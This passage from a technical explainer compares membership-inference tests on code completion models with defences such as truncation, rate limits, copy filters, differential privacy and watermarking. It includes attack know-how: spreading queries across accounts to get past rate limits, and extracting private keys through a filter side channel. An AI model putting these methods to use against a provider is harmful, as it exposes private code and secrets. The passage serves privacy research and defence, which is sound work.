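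Yi and Li also measured how much a tester loses by seeing only text. On GPT-4.1-mini, SimMIA's AUC was 0.85 with text alone and 0.94 with log probabilities. The date problem affects both figures, but the comparison suggests that sampling recovers much of the signal and that log probabilities still help.

### One greedy token per position

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) show in *Leaky Students* that a model's most likely token can be enough to reveal whether an example was used in training, without repeated sampling or probabilities. They studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each training problem, the student writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Only the teacher can see a reference solution. The tester has a problem and its solution, and wants to know whether they were part of this training.

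The tester first gives the student both the problem and the solution, and samples eight answers. At each position in those answers, the tester then supplies only the problem and the answer so far, and asks for the most likely next token. Eight reference models, which the tester trained without the candidate, make the same prediction. Each position adds to the score as follows:

| | Student predicts the token in the answer | Student predicts another token |
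|---|---|---|
| No reference model predicts it | +1 | 0 |
| At least one reference model predicts it | 0 | −0.04 |

The final score is the total divided by the number of positions. Easy tokens add nothing when the student and at least one reference model predict them correctly. The evidence comes mainly from positions where only the student predicts the token. Song and Shmatikov's one-word test had no such comparison at each position.

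On programming problems, the AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.788 across five small student models. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught between 8% and 41% of members. A version with log probabilities had higher AUCs, from 0.839 to 0.901.

These results are less open to the objection about dates. The members and non-members came from the same collection of problems, and the researchers matched them by source, length and, where available, difficulty rating. When they replaced the student with a reference model that had not trained on the candidates, the AUC stayed between 0.474 and 0.541 on every task, about what guessing would give.

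However, Lu and colleagues assume the tester has access to the student's starting model, the teacher, the training settings and similar data. The test takes an average of 4,045 to 8,192 queries per candidate, depending on the student and task, in addition to sampling the answers. The students were also trained on the code problems for enough steps to make about eight passes.

### One long suggestion or five alternatives?

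A suggestion several tokens long and a list of five alternatives for one token give a tester different information. If training moves `toml` from seventh place to third, only the list shows the change. If the model has memorised the whole line, the list shows only that `toml` ranks first, while a long suggestion produced by greedy decoding shows that every token of `toml.load(f)` ranks first given the tokens before it.

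A long match is strong evidence if the model rarely produces one for new code. As a rough guide, suppose each prediction is independent and has the accuracy Wan and colleagues measured. The LSTM would complete ten tokens correctly 3.1% of the time in its training files and 0.2% of the time in new ones, a ratio of about 15. For CodeGPT, the figures would be 7.0% and 4.9%, so a ten-token match would be much weaker evidence.

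After the first wrong token, the rest of the suggestion reveals little about the true code. If the model suggests `json.load(f)` and `json` is wrong, `.load(f)` may look right, but the model generated it to follow `json`. Yi and Li saw this effect when they replaced word-by-word sampling in SimMIA with longer continuations, which lowered the AUC on 32-word texts from 0.70 to 0.56.

A tester can get past the first mistake in a suggestion by correcting it and requesting another suggestion. Each request then reveals a run of correct tokens and the next error. CodeGPT's first choice was wrong for 23.3% of tokens in its training files, so a 1,000-token file would take about 233 requests if the suggestions were long enough, compared with 1,000 requests to check one token at a time. The tester would learn which true tokens ranked first, but not which of the others ranked second to fifth.

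This works only if the service always picks the most likely token. Beam search, which CodeGPT used in the Gotcha experiments, looks for the most likely sequence instead. Suppose the most likely continuation after `json` has a probability of 0.3, while `.read()` follows `f` with a probability of 0.95. The two sequences have probabilities of $0.46 \times 0.3 = 0.14$ and $0.21 \times 0.95 = 0.20$. Beam search would suggest `f.read()`, even though `f` is only the second most likely first token.

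### Using these tests in an editor

The five tests differ in which training stage they examine and how much they ask of the model:

| Test | Training stage | Models | Queries per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotcha | fine-tuning | open code models | 1 |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | fine-tuning | open models, mostly for code | 12 |
| SimMIA | pretraining | open models and commercial APIs | about 200 per word |
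| WPMIA | pretraining | open models and commercial APIs | about 300 per word |
| Lu and colleagues | distillation | open student models | 4,045–8,192 on average |

A programmer could collect the 12 completions for AdvPrompt-MIA by hand in an ordinary editor. The methods that need thousands of queries would require a program that sends requests directly, and the service might limit how many it accepts. The experiments on commercial APIs also instructed the model to return just one token or word, whereas an editor normally sets how much code to request. A tester could keep only the first word of each suggestion, but repeated requests would be useful only if the service sampled at random.

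As with rank tests, the best target is probably a company's own fine-tuned assistant. An employee might know the base model and have some of the training files, which is close to what AdvPrompt-MIA assumes. An outsider testing Copilot would not know the training procedure or have a set of files confirmed to be in the training data. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* excludes commercial systems, citing the lack of access to training data and possible legal problems.

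## How well does truncation work as a defence?

Truncation weakens some membership tests and makes others take more work, but it doesn't change what the model has memorised. The first measurements come from classifiers rather than code models. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the shadow-model method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tested several defences against it, including cutting the output to the few most likely classes.

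### Three classes, one class or a bare label

One classifier sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, and another predicted which of 100 procedures a hospital patient had undergone. Each was trained on 10,000 records. Half the records tested came from the training data, so guessing whether a record did would have been right half the time.

| What the attacker sees | Attack accuracy, purchases | Attack accuracy, hospital |
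|---|---|---|
| All 100 probabilities | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Top three classes with probabilities | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Top class with its probability | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Top class only | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Hiding the probabilities of 97 of the 100 classes made no difference to the attack, and hiding two more made very little. Most of the evidence was in the top class's probability, because these models were more confident about records they had trained on. Removing that probability too cut the attack's advantage over guessing by more than half on the purchase data, but by less than a third on the hospital data.

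When the model returned only a label, the attack on the purchase data still identified 99% of members, but it also flagged about two-thirds of non-members as members. Shokri and colleagues explain that a label alone still leaks information about membership because the model mislabels members and non-members differently.

Song and Shmatikov found that cutting the list to five words removed most of the evidence on Reddit comments. Their tester had ranked words but no probabilities, and relied on words far down the list. Truncation is therefore a fairly strong defence when the evidence comes from low-ranked words, but a poor one when the service still gives a probability for the first item.

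### Why hiding scores isn't enough

Truncation is a form of what Choquette-Choo and colleagues call "confidence masking", which hides or distorts a model's scores but leaves its chosen label unchanged. Their label-only attack on the hospital data used 10,000 queries per record and was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an attack that used the scores. An attack that only checked whether the label was correct was right 73.9% of the time, about the same as Shokri and colleagues' result from labels in 2016. The 2016 figures therefore understate what an attacker who can make many queries can learn from labels.

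Researchers disagreed about this risk. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, wrote that an attacker who had only labels could do no more than check whether each label was correct. In nearly all their experiments, the best attack had less than 1.5 times the advantage of that simple check. But none of the attacks they compared made small changes to a record and queried the model again. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' label-only attack did, and on the purchase data it had 2.2 times the advantage of the simple check.

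Some defences looked better than they were because researchers tested them against attackers who didn't take the defence into account. In one case, the attacker had learned from shadow models without the defence, so the attack worked less well on the target's distorted scores. As a quick check for this mistake, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing an attack that uses scores with one that only checks the labels. If the attack that uses scores does worse, the defence is probably hiding the evidence rather than removing it.

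Rounding the scores has the same weakness. In Shokri and colleagues' experiments, rounding to three decimal places had no effect on the attack, and rounding to one reduced its accuracy only to 0.89 and 0.81. In the `load_settings` example, rounding to one place would turn the 0.46 for `json` into 0.5 and the 0.015 for `toml` into 0. This would spoil a loss test on `toml`, but if the list were sorted before rounding, the tokens would stay in the same order and a rank test would still work.

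*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) combines masking with a change to training. Its method, HAMP, trains a classifier to be less confident, then replaces its scores with those from random inputs while keeping the classes in their original order. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, attacks identified 94% fewer members, and accuracy fell by 0.46% on average. If a developer adapted HAMP to code completion, replacing the scores would leave the order of the completions unchanged, so only the change to training could protect against a rank test.

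### What a shorter list changes for code

With a shorter code completion list, the tester needs more positions, or more requests at each position if the service has a setting that reveals hidden tokens.

If the service offers no such setting, truncation can rule out tests that depend on ranks far down the list, such as CodeMI with its full histogram. The provider loses almost nothing by truncating, since programmers rarely want to read suggestions that far down.

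Truncation does not guarantee a limit on what someone can learn from many lists, and it does not stop a tool from reproducing a passage whose tokens all rank first. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, further training reduced extraction by a larger factor than API limits did.

### Limits on the number of requests

A rate limit affects expensive tests much more than cheap ones. Suppose a service allows 1,000 requests a day for each account:

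| Test | Requests needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompt-MIA, one piece of code | 12 | under 20 minutes' share of the day's allowance |
| CodeMI with 20 chosen positions, one file | 20 | under half an hour's share |
| Lu and colleagues' test, one candidate | 4,045–8,192 on average | 4 to 8 days |
| SimMIA, a 1,000-word file | about 200,000 | 200 days |
| WPMIA, a 1,000-word file | about 300,000 | 300 days |

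The limit would make SimMIA and WPMIA impractical from one account, but would hardly affect AdvPrompt-MIA. A provider can't set the limit very low, because an editor may send a request whenever the programmer pauses. An attacker can also spread the requests over many accounts, which is why Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that query limits would be a suitable defence. In their image experiments, fewer than 100 queries were enough to beat the simple label check by four percentage points.

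Researchers have also been looking for attacks that need fewer queries. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks on classifiers usually take many queries and do poorly at low false positive rates, and proposes one that uses only one query.

A provider might use a filter that looks for suspicious patterns instead of counting requests. To catch someone using many accounts, the filter has to compare requests from different users. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) shows that this can create a new leak, because rejecting a request for resembling an earlier one can reveal what somebody else asked.

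### Filters that block copied code

Unlike truncation, a filter can prevent a tool from displaying exact copies of its training data, but it may let near-copies through. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) reports that Copilot, with its filter on, still produced memorised code with changes such as new variable names. In one case it wrote out a well-known algorithm word for word as a comment. Some of the prompts asked for a different style, but others only supplied text that appears many times in a public dataset.

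The filter can also reveal membership. Suppose a tool suggests `toml.load(f)` with its filter off and something else with the filter on. If the model always picks its most likely output, the filter must have blocked the first suggestion, so that code was in the collection the filter checks. Debenedetti and colleagues applied this to Copilot, whose users could switch the filter off. They tested changes to tqdm, a popular Python library, and found that Copilot could generate all the code added after October 2021 with the filter on. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around then.

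The test made mistakes on older code, probably because Copilot's filter looked for approximate matches. It also assumes that the filter checks the same code that the model trained on. If a provider kept adding new repositories to the filter's index but not to the training data, the test would reveal what was in the index rather than what the model trained on.

That index can expose secrets the model never learned. In a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 private keys to a filter without training the model on them. They recovered about 90% of the keys by observing which outputs the filter blocked. This took an average of more than 300,000 queries per key. A rate limit would help against this attack, and leaving private material out of the index would prevent it.

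### Changing the training instead

Shokri and colleagues got better results from L2 regularisation than from truncation. This change to training penalises large weights, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. On the purchase data, a moderate penalty lowered the attack's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.77 and raised the classifier's own accuracy on new records from 0.66 to 0.72. A stronger penalty lowered the attack's accuracy to 0.53, close to guessing, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.63. On the hospital data, lowering the attack's accuracy to 0.52 reduced the classifier's accuracy much more, from 0.55 to 0.35.

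Regularisation has no guarantee attached, and a new attack might still find a difference between members and non-members. Differential privacy provides a guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, $M$ the training procedure and $S$ any set of possible results. The procedure has $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if

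$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

In words, adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^\epsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The number $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget. If $\delta$ is zero and the attacker starts with even odds, no membership test can be right more often than $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$:

| Privacy budget $\epsilon$ | $e^\epsilon$ | Highest possible accuracy |
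|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | above 99.99% |
| 30 | about 10 trillion | almost 100% |

This limit holds for any number of queries, because once training ends, the model's answers depend on the training data only through its weights. It also holds for someone who sees every probability or has the weights, whereas truncation sets no comparable limit.

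### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Grigorenko and colleagues used it to fine-tune Mellum, JetBrains' code model, and their settings show what each step does:

1. The trainer takes a batch of about 512 samples and computes a separate gradient for each one. Ordinary training needs only their average.
2. The trainer measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that is longer than 0.5. A gradient of length 2 shrinks to a quarter of its size. This step, called clipping, limits how far one sample can push the model.
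3. The trainer adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise and divides by the size of the batch. In each direction, the noise in the total had a standard deviation of about 0.14, or 27% of the most that one sample could contribute.
4. The trainer updates the model with this noisy average, and a program called a privacy accountant adds the cost of the step to the running total for $\epsilon$.

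A surprising token such as `toml` tends to produce a larger gradient than a predictable one, so clipping reduces it more. The added noise then makes it harder to tell whether the file was in the batch. If thousands of files contain the same pattern, their combined gradients outweigh the noise, so the model can still learn how programmers usually write code.

To reduce the noise needed, Grigorenko and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. The noise they added was still small compared with what one sample could contribute, which helps explain why the final $\epsilon$ was about 30.

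### What JetBrains measured

The study compared the private model with an ordinary one fine-tuned on the same internal collection of Kotlin code, and with Mellum before this fine-tuning. ChrF++ measures how many short sequences of characters and words a completion shares with the real code. The judge is another language model that rates each completion. The last quality score is higher when long runs of lines match the real code.

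| Model | Training samples | ChrF++ | Judge | Matching lines | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 69.35 | 0.676 | 0.532 | not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8 million | 75.26 | 0.753 | 0.643 | 0.901 |
| Private fine-tuning | 80,000 | 74.78 | 0.730 | 0.613 | 0.606 |

The private model kept 92% of the improvement in ChrF++, but only about 70% in the judge's rating and 73% in matching lines. Grigorenko and colleagues call the loss of quality statistically insignificant, which seems right for ChrF++, where the gap is about the size of the reported uncertainty. On the other two scores, the gap is at least four times the uncertainty, so the loss is probably real, though modest.

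The fall in AUC from 0.901 to 0.606 is large, but it may not be due entirely to the noise. The private model trained on one-hundredth as much data, in a single pass of roughly 156 updates, because further training would have exceeded the privacy budget. This gave it far less opportunity to memorise, but each sample also made up a larger share of its data, which can make membership easier to detect. The study did not include an ordinary model trained on the same 80,000 samples, which would have shown how much of the fall came from the noise and clipping.

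The formal guarantee can't explain the fall either, since an $\epsilon$ of 30 allows an almost perfect attack. The protection was shown by experiment, and a stronger attack might do better. The AUC of 0.606 is still above chance, although Grigorenko and colleagues compare the remaining risk to a coin flip.

The attacker in this study saw the loss or the token probabilities, so the results don't show how much less a five-item list from either model would reveal.

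### A comparison on equal data

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, avoided the problem of unequal data by fine-tuning six code models, with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, on the same 25 Python repositories. They trained four versions of each model for six passes each. One version used ordinary training, and the other three used private training with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, 1 and 10.

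They measured extraction rather than membership. For each of 3,000 snippets from the training data, they gave the model 50 tokens, sampled five continuations and checked for an exact or close match with the next 50. They excluded snippets that the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. At an $\epsilon$ of 10, private training reduced memorisation of licences by about 70%, of import statements by almost 100%, and of control-flow code, such as loops and conditions, by only about 20%. Lowering $\epsilon$ further made little difference.

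This is better evidence that private training itself reduces memorisation, since the data and the number of passes were the same. The evidence on how it affects performance is weaker. Catal and colleagues found no significant loss on two sets of programming problems, but with only six models, their statistical test could detect a loss only if all six got worse. *PrivCode* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the noise inevitably makes a model less useful. It proposes training in two stages, the first to learn from the code under privacy constraints and the second to recover the lost quality.

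Both experiments started from models already trained on code. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that private training of image classifiers also worked best when it started from a pretrained model. When they trained from scratch, they needed an $\epsilon$ above 100 to match the accuracy of non-private models. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so code from the original training remains as exposed as before.

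The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Catal and colleagues protected individual training samples, and a long file can fill several of them. If a function appears in ten samples, the limit for the whole function is closer to $10\epsilon$ than to $\epsilon$. Debenedetti and colleagues show that removing duplicates first to avoid this problem can invalidate the guarantee. Adding one record may cause the developer to delete several others, so the training sets with and without that record differ by more than one record.

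### What the code owner loses

Truncation hides evidence from code owners as well as attackers. In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) present membership inference as a way to trace training data back to its owners and enforce their rights, and stress that a low false positive rate is critical in legal settings. A short list makes a low rate harder to achieve because the owner has less evidence to separate members from non-members.

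Truncation can hurt a code owner more than an attacker. An attacker looking for a password needs only the model's first choice at each step, and can try the result to see if it works. An owner who wants to show that a model trained on an ordinary function may need the ranks that the truncated list leaves out. The provider can still see the full output and usually knows what was in the training data, so in a dispute between the two, truncation withholds evidence only from the owner.

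A short list is most justified when a company has fine-tuned a model on private code. Membership tests work relatively well on such models (AUC 0.901), and an outsider who can see the probabilities could confirm that a confidential function was in the data. Programmers who use the tool would lose very little if the company withheld the probabilities.

Secrecy is a weaker argument for truncation when a large model is trained on public code, because anyone can already read most of that code. Code owners have more reason to want full output, which would give them better clues about whether the model was trained on their code, but seldom proof. Even when given every probability, current tests do little better than guessing on ordinary code from pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues' objection that false positives can't be measured would still apply.

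### Evidence that doesn't need the full ranking

Owners can prepare better evidence by watermarking their code before they publish it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner puts in the code and later looks for in the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues accept watermarked training data as a sound basis for a claim, along with random strings and verbatim extraction.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that make a model respond distinctively to particular questions. It reports an AUC above 0.86 even after someone has paraphrased all the marked text, because some markers affect the topics a model brings up rather than its exact words. The paper takes its estimates of marker strength from earlier membership studies, so the result depends on those estimates holding for the model in question. It also concerns documents in general,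 whereas a marker in code has to leave the program working.

A random string could work with a short list too, although Zhang and colleagues' version ranks the strings by loss. Suppose an owner picks one of 1,000 made-up function names at random and uses it throughout a repository. Later, the owner types the code that comes before the name and looks at the list of suggestions. If the model never trained on the repository or a copy of it, the list can't depend on which name the owner picked. A list of five can contain at most five of the 1,000 names, so the chance that it includes the right one is at most 0.5%. With a single suggestion, the chance is at most 0.1%.

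This calculation limits false accusations, but it doesn't make detection likely. If the name appears in only a few files, the model might not learn it well enough to include it in the completion list. The owner also has to fix the prompt and the number of attempts in advance, since trying many prompts and reporting only the successful one would raise the chance of a false match.

Differential privacy could also defeat this test. With a strict enough privacy budget, one owner's marker would barely affect the model's completions, even if the provider had copied the whole repository without permission. An owner who objects to the copying would have less evidence than under truncation, where a well-learned name can still reach the top of the list.

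If a provider discloses its training data, code owners don't need to infer anything from the model. StarCoder's training files came from The Stack, which is public, so an owner can search it for a file. A provider with a confidential collection could offer a service that checks whether submitted code is in it. This would give owners of public code a direct answer, but it would also give attackers a perfect membership test for private code. The provider would therefore need to restrict private-code searches to people who can show that the code is theirs, or let an independent auditor run them.
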